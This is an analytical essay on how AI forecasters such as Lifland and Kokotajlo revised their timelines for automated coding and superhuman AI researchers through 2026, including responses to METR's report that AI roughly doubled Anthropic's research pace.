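Lifland has given several different reasons for his revisions. In 2021 his dates roughly matched Karnofsky's published ones, and he discounted shorter timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were selected for believing in them. In July 2022 he moved his forecast ten years earlier after AI did better than he had forecast on MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he had reached 2038 by 2024, though he mentions GPT-4 and Cotra's revision. He attributes his next move, to 2035, partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Later in 2024 he moved again because his own model gave earlier dates than he expected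 and AI did better than he would have guessed on a test of research engineering.

Lifland's history of revisions involves evidence, modelling, a published anchor and other people's opinions. Lifland keeps better records than most forecasters but still can't fully explain a 12-year change in the forecast, so we should be careful with anyone's recollection of why they revised.

### The year in the title

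When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The team kept the 2027 date, which matched Kokotajlo's earlier median and which all of them still considered one of the most likely years.

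Lifland thought the title of *AI 2027* had made many people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He was glad that readers had taken seriously the idea that AGI might come soon, but some had fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

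The title *AI 2027* had become a published anchor, and it affected how people read later revisions. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had changed its mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and that this moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

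According to the AI Futures Project, some of the coverage made three mistakes. Journalists implied that the group had been confident about 2027. They compared its old modal year with a new median, or with what the new model gave when every input was set to its median value. They also took the results on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's inputs. (The site said whose inputs they were, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default.)

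Together these mistakes made the change look like a delay of about five years. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his median for automated coding was late 2029, not the early 2030s. He had become less confident about an early date but had not withdrawn it. Lifland said on AXRP that their most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029, and that he believed Kokotajlo gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

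People also misjudged other forecasters' revisions. One forecaster, whose median date for the full automation of AI research moved from about January 2032 to January 2034 during 2025, complained that people thought it had moved much further.

The difference between two median dates can misstate the delay a forecaster expects between the events. Lifland's medians were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AGI, but he expected AGI to follow the automated coder by only about 15 months. The medians are further apart because both forecasts have long tails of late dates, and adding an uncertain delay to an uncertain start moves the median by more than the typical delay.

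The coverage shows why Cotra worried about her incentives. The group had said from the start that it was uncertain, and it gave reasons for its modest revision, but some headlines treated the revision as an admission of error. Forecasters who expect that response have a reason not to update their published dates.

### Later dates in 2025

When Kokotajlo moved his median to 2029 in August 2025, he cited "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general", according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed its own, later dates to the research behind *AI 2027*. Lifland moved to 2033 at about the same time because of corrections to the group's model and a finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

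The AI Futures Project then replaced its model. *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. With Lifland's inputs, the predicted date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group calculated what caused this five-year difference. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineers, much faster and in many copies.

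| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff | about 1 year later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly time-horizon growth | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this revision came directly from a measurement, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Most of the rest came from rethinking or correcting the model. The old version contained an unnoticed assumption that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A bug had also overstated the speed-up from AI in the years before full automation.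 The group concluded that its modelling had changed its views more than the new evidence had.

Lifland's own forecast had moved less than the model's. In April 2025 the old model gave him December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had said 2030 because he suspected it contained mistakes he couldn't identify. Because he had reserved some probability for the model being wrong, he had less to correct when the mistakes turned up. He made a similar but smaller allowance with the new model.

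Kokotajlo followed the new model over his intuition that automated coding was less than five years away. He thought the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 was probably temporary. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, and they couldn't keep expanding it at that rate. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. Two weeks later Cotra relied on the same average in her forecast of 24 hours, and the median expert on the LEAP panel did much the same in the spring. Kokotajlo at least had a specific mechanism in mind, which other people could check.

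He also wrote that he would move to earlier dates if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and to later dates if revenue at most doubled. He added that private information made him expect his next revision to be towards earlier dates. He should then have moved his estimate in December, by conservation of expected evidence, unless he also saw a small chance of a large move towards later dates.

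### Earlier dates in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company has reached it when the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

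This time, most of the stated reasons came from data. METR had measured several new models, including Opus 4.6, and their time horizons continued the faster trend that Kokotajlo had expected to fade. The trend was also steeper on a new version of METR's test. Because of these results and a fresh look at the older ones, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

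Kokotajlo also revised his judgement of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of the two changes. The longest measured 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, which would finish in late 2031 at 5.5 months per doubling and in spring 2030 at 4 months. Lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward by about another six months. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than these because his model lets the doublings speed up. On this calculation, about three-quarters of the change came from the measured trend and a quarter from his new judgement about what the milestone requires.

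The two changes may not be independent. Opus 4.6 made the trend look steeper, and it also led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. Lowering it was justified if the model was more useful in practice than its measured horizon implied. But if he made both changes in response to the same impressive performance, he counted some evidence twice.

The group also cited sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annual rate of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Another reason was that some researchers at AI companies continued to predict, in public and in private, that automated AI research would come even sooner than the group expected. The group gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

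### August 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines "haven't changed much" and had shortened slightly. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Halstead, who gave his forecast for the first time, said January 2029.

This was a larger change for Kokotajlo than the summary suggests. His median went from about 26 months away in April to 15 months away four months later, a drop of about two-fifths.

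The group had added two ways to estimate the date, because nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the uplift is *U* now, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of *A*, and the gain above 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

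$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{A-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give about 21 months (5 × log₂ 19) and a date of May 2028.

He read surveys of Anthropic staff as pointing to a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he used five, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed that growth was slower. With 3.6 months, the formula gives about November 2027, so the slower doubling time added about six months in this simple calculation. Readers can rarely make even a rough estimate of the effect of deference from published forecasts.

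The current uplift is also uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. If the true uplift were 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates were right, the date would be about a year later, in spring 2029.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. He hadn't calculated the answers while choosing the inputs, but he chose the inputs to all three methods himself and already had a view of the right date. His previous date may have acted as an anchor, which would make the methods agree more than they should. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before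 he set his own inputs for it.

From August, the group also specified that its dates assumed AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier versions had not made clear whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they did while others had assumed they didn't. Part of any difference between the August dates and earlier ones could therefore come from the change in the question.

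### FutureSearch's collection

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch plotted forecasts from 13 named people, the Metaculus community and itself to see whether others had revised in the same pattern. The people include Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Todd, Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each had given at least two dated forecasts, with some indication of uncertainty, for roughly when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

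From 2023 to 2025, most of these forecasters moved their estimates earlier. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their estimate moved it earlier.

That unanimity among forecasters who revised is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out anyone who looked at the same results and kept the same date. Forecasters whose views have just changed also have more reason to publish than those whose views haven't. FutureSearch chose people it thought had the best records, and most famous people in AI are missing because they don't give precise dates or don't update them.

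The comparison is also rough. FutureSearch grouped the forecasts into four periods and had to estimate some of the uncertainty ranges. It accepted definitions of AGI that it admitted were a stretch, and some forecasters changed their definitions between forecasts.

The forecasters are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked together on *AI 2027*, and Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch contributed to its timelines research. Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt, Cotra has deferred to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, and nearly all the forecasters follow METR's measurements. One surprisingly good model could have changed the whole group's forecasts. The collection shows that opinion among closely connected forecasters changed direction in early 2026, but not that many people reached the same conclusion independently.

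In October 2025, FutureSearch took the *AI 2027* team's shift to later dates as light evidence that it had been right to expect slower progress. Six months later, the team had moved its dates earlier again. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) then moved its own date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. Much of its explanation concerned events that resembled the *AI 2027* scenario, such as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and a model whose hacking skill emerged from its coding skill. The writer admitted that he couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details had come true. The one-year revision was modest, but such parallels are easy to overweight because readers notice them more than the parts that didn't happen.

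### Responsiveness or overreaction?

Forecasters who move their dates later one year and earlier the next are not stuck on their old dates, but they may be overreacting to the latest result. If so, their revisions should tend to reverse, because each one goes too far and the next undoes part of it. At first sight, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions fit this pattern.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they had moved their forecasts later mainly because they had found mistakes and omissions in their model. In April 2026, they kept the corrected model and moved their forecasts earlier because of new measurements. The second revision didn't undo the first, since the same measurements would have given even earlier dates in the old model. Kokotajlo's April median for AGI was only about a year from his median when *AI 2027* appeared, but he had better reasons for it.

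He had also listed in December what would change his forecast, and he revised it in April for reasons on that list. Tetlock's political experts, by contrast, made excuses when events contradicted their predictions. A reason given before a revision deserves more trust, because anyone can find one afterwards.

Some revisions look more like overreaction. Slightly slow progress contributed to the later dates in 2025, and fast progress contributed to the earlier ones in 2026, when single measurements had confidence intervals more than tenfold wide. Kokotajlo's growing certainty would also need strong evidence to justify it. In January 2026 he gave slightly better than even odds of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029. By August he gave a 90% chance by April 2030, which implies nearly 90% by the end of 2029. Eight months of results would have to supply a likelihood ratio of roughly seven to justify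 that change, more than twice the ratio implied by Cotra's revision after two years of evidence and reconsideration, though clearer wording of the question may explain some of the increase.

Lifland used the same model and data, and his median also shifted earlier by about two years between January and August. But he put his 90th percentile in 2070, forty years after Kokotajlo's. The two men seem to have moved their medians by similar amounts because they shared the same evidence, and to have relied on their own judgement for their starting medians and how much uncertainty to allow.

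One reversal is too few to measure a tendency. The group plans to publish its forecasts with full probabilities about once a quarter, which would eventually let researchers run the tests that economists use on professional forecasters. The group is overreacting if its later revisions regularly reverse its earlier ones, but its members may still be updating too slowly if the revisions keep going in the same direction, as they did from January to August 2026.

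## One report in November 2026 and the revisions that followed

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Five days later the AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates had hardly changed in August, moved them forward by a year or more. The causes of most revisions are hard to identify because many influences build up over months. In this case, a single document came out on a known day, and several forecasters had recorded their views shortly before it.

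### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration.

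According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

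The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

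The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, Mythos, in spring 2026, and its public models alone could suggest a single jump with no change in pace. The unreleased models METR included are evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump brings later milestones closer only once, while a faster rate keeps bringing them closer.

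Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust, though they can examine the figure of 1.9.

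### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's estimate into a forecast. They first estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. Progress at 1.9 times the historical rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, which gives a pace of 1.72. A 50% share would give 1.45.

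They then checked their model's prediction. The model simulates many futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was under 4%. He had chosen those inputs less than three months earlier.

Next they discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. This is *conditioning*, an application of Bayes' rule:

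$$P(\text{date}\mid\text{match})=\frac{P(\text{date and match})}{P(\text{match})}$$

Perhaps a few dozen of a thousand futures remain, and the forecast is based on the dates in those. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A company has reached that milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028.

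Adding a second condition, that AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, moved the forecast date later because a higher starting point in May implies slower growth by November. The futures that match only the November condition include many in which AI contributed almost nothing in May and then improved very quickly. If the speed-up rose from 1.05 to 1.7 in six months, the part above 1 would have grown 14-fold, doubling about every seven weeks. If it rose from 1.2 to 1.7, that part would have grown only 3.5-fold, doubling about every fourteen weeks.

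Lifland and colleagues compared the result with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed-up per point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
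| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it allows automation to speed up further automation. Also, in the futures it keeps, AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, had usually matched a typical researcher's by September. Most of the methods rely on data from one company, so the agreement among the five dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

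### What a surprise says about the model

A surprise this large is evidence against the model as well as evidence about AI. If the result had a 4% chance under the model and a 20% chance given some unspecified error in it, someone who had been 90% confident that the model was broadly right should now be 64% confident. If the chance under the model had been 1%, she should now be 31% confident.

Filtering doesn't address this doubt, because it selects unusual inputs that make the old model fit and then uses the same model to forecast what happens next. Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem and looked for errors in the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about where they had gone wrong. Their overall forecasts were less extreme than the filtered result. All of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance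 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The estimate of 1.7 could also be wrong. Suppose the model gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up is about 1.7, 20% that it is about 1.3, and 76% that it is about 1.1. Suppose also that the chance of METR reporting what it did was 50% in the first case, 15% in the second and 2% in the third. By Bayes' rule, the chances of the three speed-ups become 31%, 46% and 23%. A speed-up of 1.3 is now the most likely, even though METR's finding is more than three times as likely if the true figure is 1.7. Keeping only the futures near 1.7 treats a rough estimate as exact. Someone who trusted the old model should have kept many of the slower futures too, with less weight.

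The group was right to make a large revision, because the finding strongly contradicted forecasts it had just made. But February 2027 is better understood as the date the old model gives if METR's central estimate is exactly right, not as a forecast.

### Other people who moved

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She mainly argued that if AI is doubling overall progress, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold.

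If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. Because it was uncertain how much of this faster improvement was due to AI, she used a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

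In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cited METR's finding, but said his views had been changing for three months because of debates with other people and AI progress in areas where answers are easy to check. He thanked Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, for helping with much of the research and writing. Patel's revision is therefore not independent of the AI Futures Project's, although the two appeared separately.

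Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He also put the chance of AI taking over within a year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said these dangers had been on his mind especially "over the last few weeks", but we can't tell from his current estimates how much his view had changed, or how much of the change was due to METR.

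Christiano's forecast soon influenced others, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already begun to shorten his timelines when he heard the interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says the interview added "further fuel", and gives Christiano's standing in the field as a reason to take him seriously. That deference is reasonable, but it means Häggström's revision adds little evidence beyond Christiano's.

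Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model extended Cotra's, separated two conclusions that others often drew together. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes moving strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. If AI has doubled the pace without a shortage of computation for experiments holding it back, the most pessimistic views about that shortage are wrong. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson had always considered that version of the objection more plausible.

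### Reasons for not moving

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that people who expect superintelligence late usually do so because they doubt that automated AI research would lead to it quickly. An automated researcher might still need data from medicine, law or business that it couldn't collect from inside an AI company. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives people with that view little reason to change their dates for superintelligence.

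He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computation for *training* models, but not in computation for *experiments*. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computation would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. Anthropic had good reason to buy more of it, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. If AI made those purchases worthwhile, some of the resulting progress is still indirectly due to AI. But a company has to pay for computation and find the chips, so progress that depends on it can't speed itself up as easily.

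Tadepalli also finds it hard to believe that AI helps researchers as much as claimed. The figure of 12 times came from polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which staff answered with emoji. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. This assumes that a team must be 49 times as large to work seven times as fast, so losing 48 of every 49 researchers would slow the company as much as losing the models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount. On the same assumptions, AI was making them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

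This seriously challenges Cotra's figure of ten but does not disprove it. OpenAI's question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The answers also concern a different company from Cotra's figure. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be only slightly higher than the survey implies.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much worse at real research than at benchmarks. Naam estimates that the best models of September would have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours if their benchmark results carried over to real work. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam acknowledges two common replies, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and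 that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so METR and Naam could both be right about what they measured. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to do poorly specified work, for which Naam's data are more relevant than an index of benchmarks.

Some forecasts still differed widely after these revisions. In a debate published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance required a serious plan.

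### Should people have moved sooner?

Mowshowitz thought many of the people who revised sharply in November were correcting an earlier mistake. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, so he was less certain of an early date than some of the people he criticised for revising late.

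He had good evidence that the main number wasn't new. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5. The documentation for its Haiku model had given about 1.7 on the index METR used, so METR's 1.9 was a small increase on a published figure. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress due to AI.

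Public data had suggested the same thing for months. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Readers who accepted that explanation had less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

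The usual defence of those who revised late is that an outside evaluator's report is stronger evidence than a company's. A company that sells AI gains from making it sound powerful. Its staff may also alarm each other, as Lambert argued in September in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), which described a culture in San Francisco that "amplifies any AI concern". If staff would report rapid acceleration almost regardless of the truth, their reports are weak evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio near one.

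Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. She thinks the company would say so with 90% probability if it were true and 60% if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The company's claim should therefore raise her estimate only to 27%. She thinks METR would confirm the claim with 70% probability if it were true and 10% if it weren't, a ratio of seven, so METR's report confirming it should then raise her estimate to 72%. Before the report appeared, she should have expected METR to confirm the claim with only about 26% probability, so she also had good reason to be surprised.

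METR's record supports a high ratio. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Having rejected the company's evidence then, METR could also have rejected its conclusions in November. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

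Some doubters had also explained their reasons in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users of its models felt about twice as productive. Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that the numbers were inflated, as *wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong recorded at the time. In spring 2026 the company suggested a fourfold gain. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, but would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were contributing eight times as much code, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. None of these figures measured the pace of AI progress, so it made sense to discount them.

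But the defence works less well for Anthropic's later statements, because they were cautious. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast, though it had become less confident of this. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same document that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under two times, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A reader who discounted Anthropic's public statements as hype would have corrected in the wrong direction. Todd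 had already found in October that company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast.

METR was also only partly independent. It chose its own questions and analysis, but Anthropic supplied most of the data and decided what readers could see. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress, METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7 are wrong for the same reason, and the forecaster in the example should use a ratio well below seven. With a ratio of two, she would end at 43% instead of 72%.

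Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore fair to someone who revised their timeline a lot because of the 1.9 figure, since almost the same figure was already public. It is less fair to someone who revised it because METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Those judgements were the most important new content, but readers couldn't check the evidence for them, so anyone who revised because of them was mostly deferring to METR. They had a good reason to defer, since METR had seen data that outsiders hadn't.

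Tadepalli, by contrast, worried about one-sided updating. If people respond strongly to a report of acceleration and barely notice OpenAI's survey a few weeks later, their forecasts will drift earlier even when the evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz compared November's revisions with what people should have believed before, while Tadepalli compared them with what people should conclude from all the evidence. Both can be right about someone who revised too slowly in September and too quickly in November.

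### What investors believed

Bond yields, like forecasters' dates, can also show how beliefs respond to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They used an *event study*, which compares prices shortly before and after a piece of news. Investors don't have to state a date, and they lose money if they misjudge the news.

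In standard theory, people who expect either to be much richer in ten years or to face a catastrophe have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher yields. A release that made transformative AI seem closer should therefore usually raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields typically fell instead, and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely.

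Bond prices respond only to news that differs from what investors expected, so a very capable model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one, even if they think AI is important. Yields also respond to inflation, government borrowing and fears about jobs, which makes it hard to convert a change in yields into a number of years on an AI timeline. Using yields avoids the problem of people publishing only when they change their minds, but a single date such as 5 November would be weak evidence, because other news moves bonds on the same day.

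### Whether "twice as fast" is becoming an anchor

METR's estimate quickly became a starting point for other people's calculations. Cotra used it to estimate how much AI was helping researchers, and Lifland and colleagues used it to filter their model. Nikola Jurkovic, who had contributed to the research behind *AI 2027*, used it to plan. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic suggests a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 and advises people working on AI safety to choose projects that could produce results within 6 to 12 months.

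The number has also begun to circulate without its qualifications. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before, leaving out the range of 1.3 to 3, the lower figure of 1.4 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. The 80% is even less secure, because METR offered it as a guess, but the calculation of 1.7 uses it as if it were a measurement.

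"Twice as fast" is already a published anchor. A revision by METR would make it easier to judge whether the figure has an anchoring effect. Suppose a second assessment finds that Anthropic is progressing at 1.4 times the old rate, with AI still responsible for 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up due to AI would fall from about 1.7 to 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected before the report. Forecasters who moved their dates a year earlier because of the first estimate should then reverse most of that change, unless they can cite other evidence that has appeared since.
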